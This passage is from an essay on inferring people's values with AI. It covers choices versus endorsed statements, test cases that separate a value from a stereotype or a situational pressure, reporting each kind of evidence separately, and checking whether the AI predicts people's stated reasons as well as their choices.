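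Even then, the estimates for individuals would be rough. Each value appeared in about 43 of a person's situations, which is enough to estimate how often they choose it to within about 15 percentage points. When people saw five of the situations again with the options in a different order, they gave the same answer 69 percent of the time. The choices were also hypothetical, so the study compares two kinds of statement and does not show what participants did when, for example, their own child's other parent broke an agreement.

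Whether the standard should be what people choose or what they endorse depends partly on what the estimate is for. A railway company that wants to predict how many people will take a slower, greener train should rely on people's choices. A system that votes on a citizen's behalf should give more weight to what the citizen endorses. When the aim is to find out what someone values, neither is enough. Something that never affects what a person does probably isn't one of their values, but a person can hold a value and regularly fail to act on it.

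The most informative step is to show people where their answers and choices conflict and ask which they would change. If the lawyer says that she ought to go home more often, her stated priority still holds. If she says that work must matter more to her than she had admitted, her choices were the better guide to her values. She should answer before she sees the AI's explanation, because it might sway her, as it did the doctoral student who came to doubt his own survey answer.

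Until then, the researcher should report the AI's agreement with each kind of evidence separately. *STONIC* (2026) applies this rule to the values that language models express. In one situation, the model GLM-4.7 gave one response the highest rating, chose a different one in a comparison, and then wrote an answer about safety and control. Averaging the three results would have hidden the conflict. Similarly, if an AI matches 90 percent of a person's questionnaire answers and 60 percent of their choices, reporting only the 75 percent average would hide the difference.

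### Questions that would expose these errors

Cases written to separate rival explanations, like the winter hike, can also expose superficial learning. For example, the patient could choose between a specialist who explains everything and a family doctor who rushes. Unlike the benchmark's imaginary users, this patient can say which explanation of their preferences is right, and they may in fact prefer family doctors.

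Five such cases will usually be enough to tell an AI that follows the value from one that follows only the specialty, even if the patient sometimes departs from their usual answer. It takes more cases to detect an AI that relies on a mixture of the two. The researcher may also fail to think of the right feature to separate from the value.

*APM* (2026) avoids some of this guesswork when testing whether models can infer style preferences, such as tone and length. It links users' attributes to their preferences at random, so a model can't succeed by relying on stereotypes or by writing the long, polite answers that judges tend to like. Researchers can't assign values to real people at random, but they can report results separately for people who defy the stereotype, such as religious people who rank tradition low. If the AI does badly on them, it has probably learned about the group rather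 than the person.

The researcher can separate values from mistakes by changing the conditions that might cause the mistakes. The lawyer could decide on Sunday, away from her boss, what time she wants to leave work each day of the coming week. If she chooses six o'clock every day, an AI that expected her to choose nine has probably mistaken the pressure to stay late for a value. This assumes that a calm decision on Sunday is a better guide to her values than a hurried one on Thursday. That seems reasonable here, though some people's Sunday plans reflect only who they wish they were.

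Questions about whole policies test patterns across decisions. In Flanigan and Si's example, a single question would expose the error: should the relative get both goods, or should each person get one? Under the weighted totals, the person answering prefers one each whenever family has a weight below two thirds. The AI that gives family all the weight predicts that they would give both to the relative. Questions about someone's own life can work the same way, by comparing two possible months instead of two evenings, or ten years of Christmases instead of one.

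Written reasons help with all of these problems, provided that the AI hasn't already seen them. In the Dutch study, the most successful methods were given them as input. A researcher could ask for a reason after each held-out choice and have the AI predict both the choice and the reason. If the AI gets 90 of 100 choices right but names the person's reason in only 45 of those, it may have been right for the wrong reason in the other 45. The person might not give the real reason. The lawyer may write "deadline" every evening without mentioning that she is afraid of her boss. But if the AI had predicted "ambition", the researcher would know to ask her about the difference.
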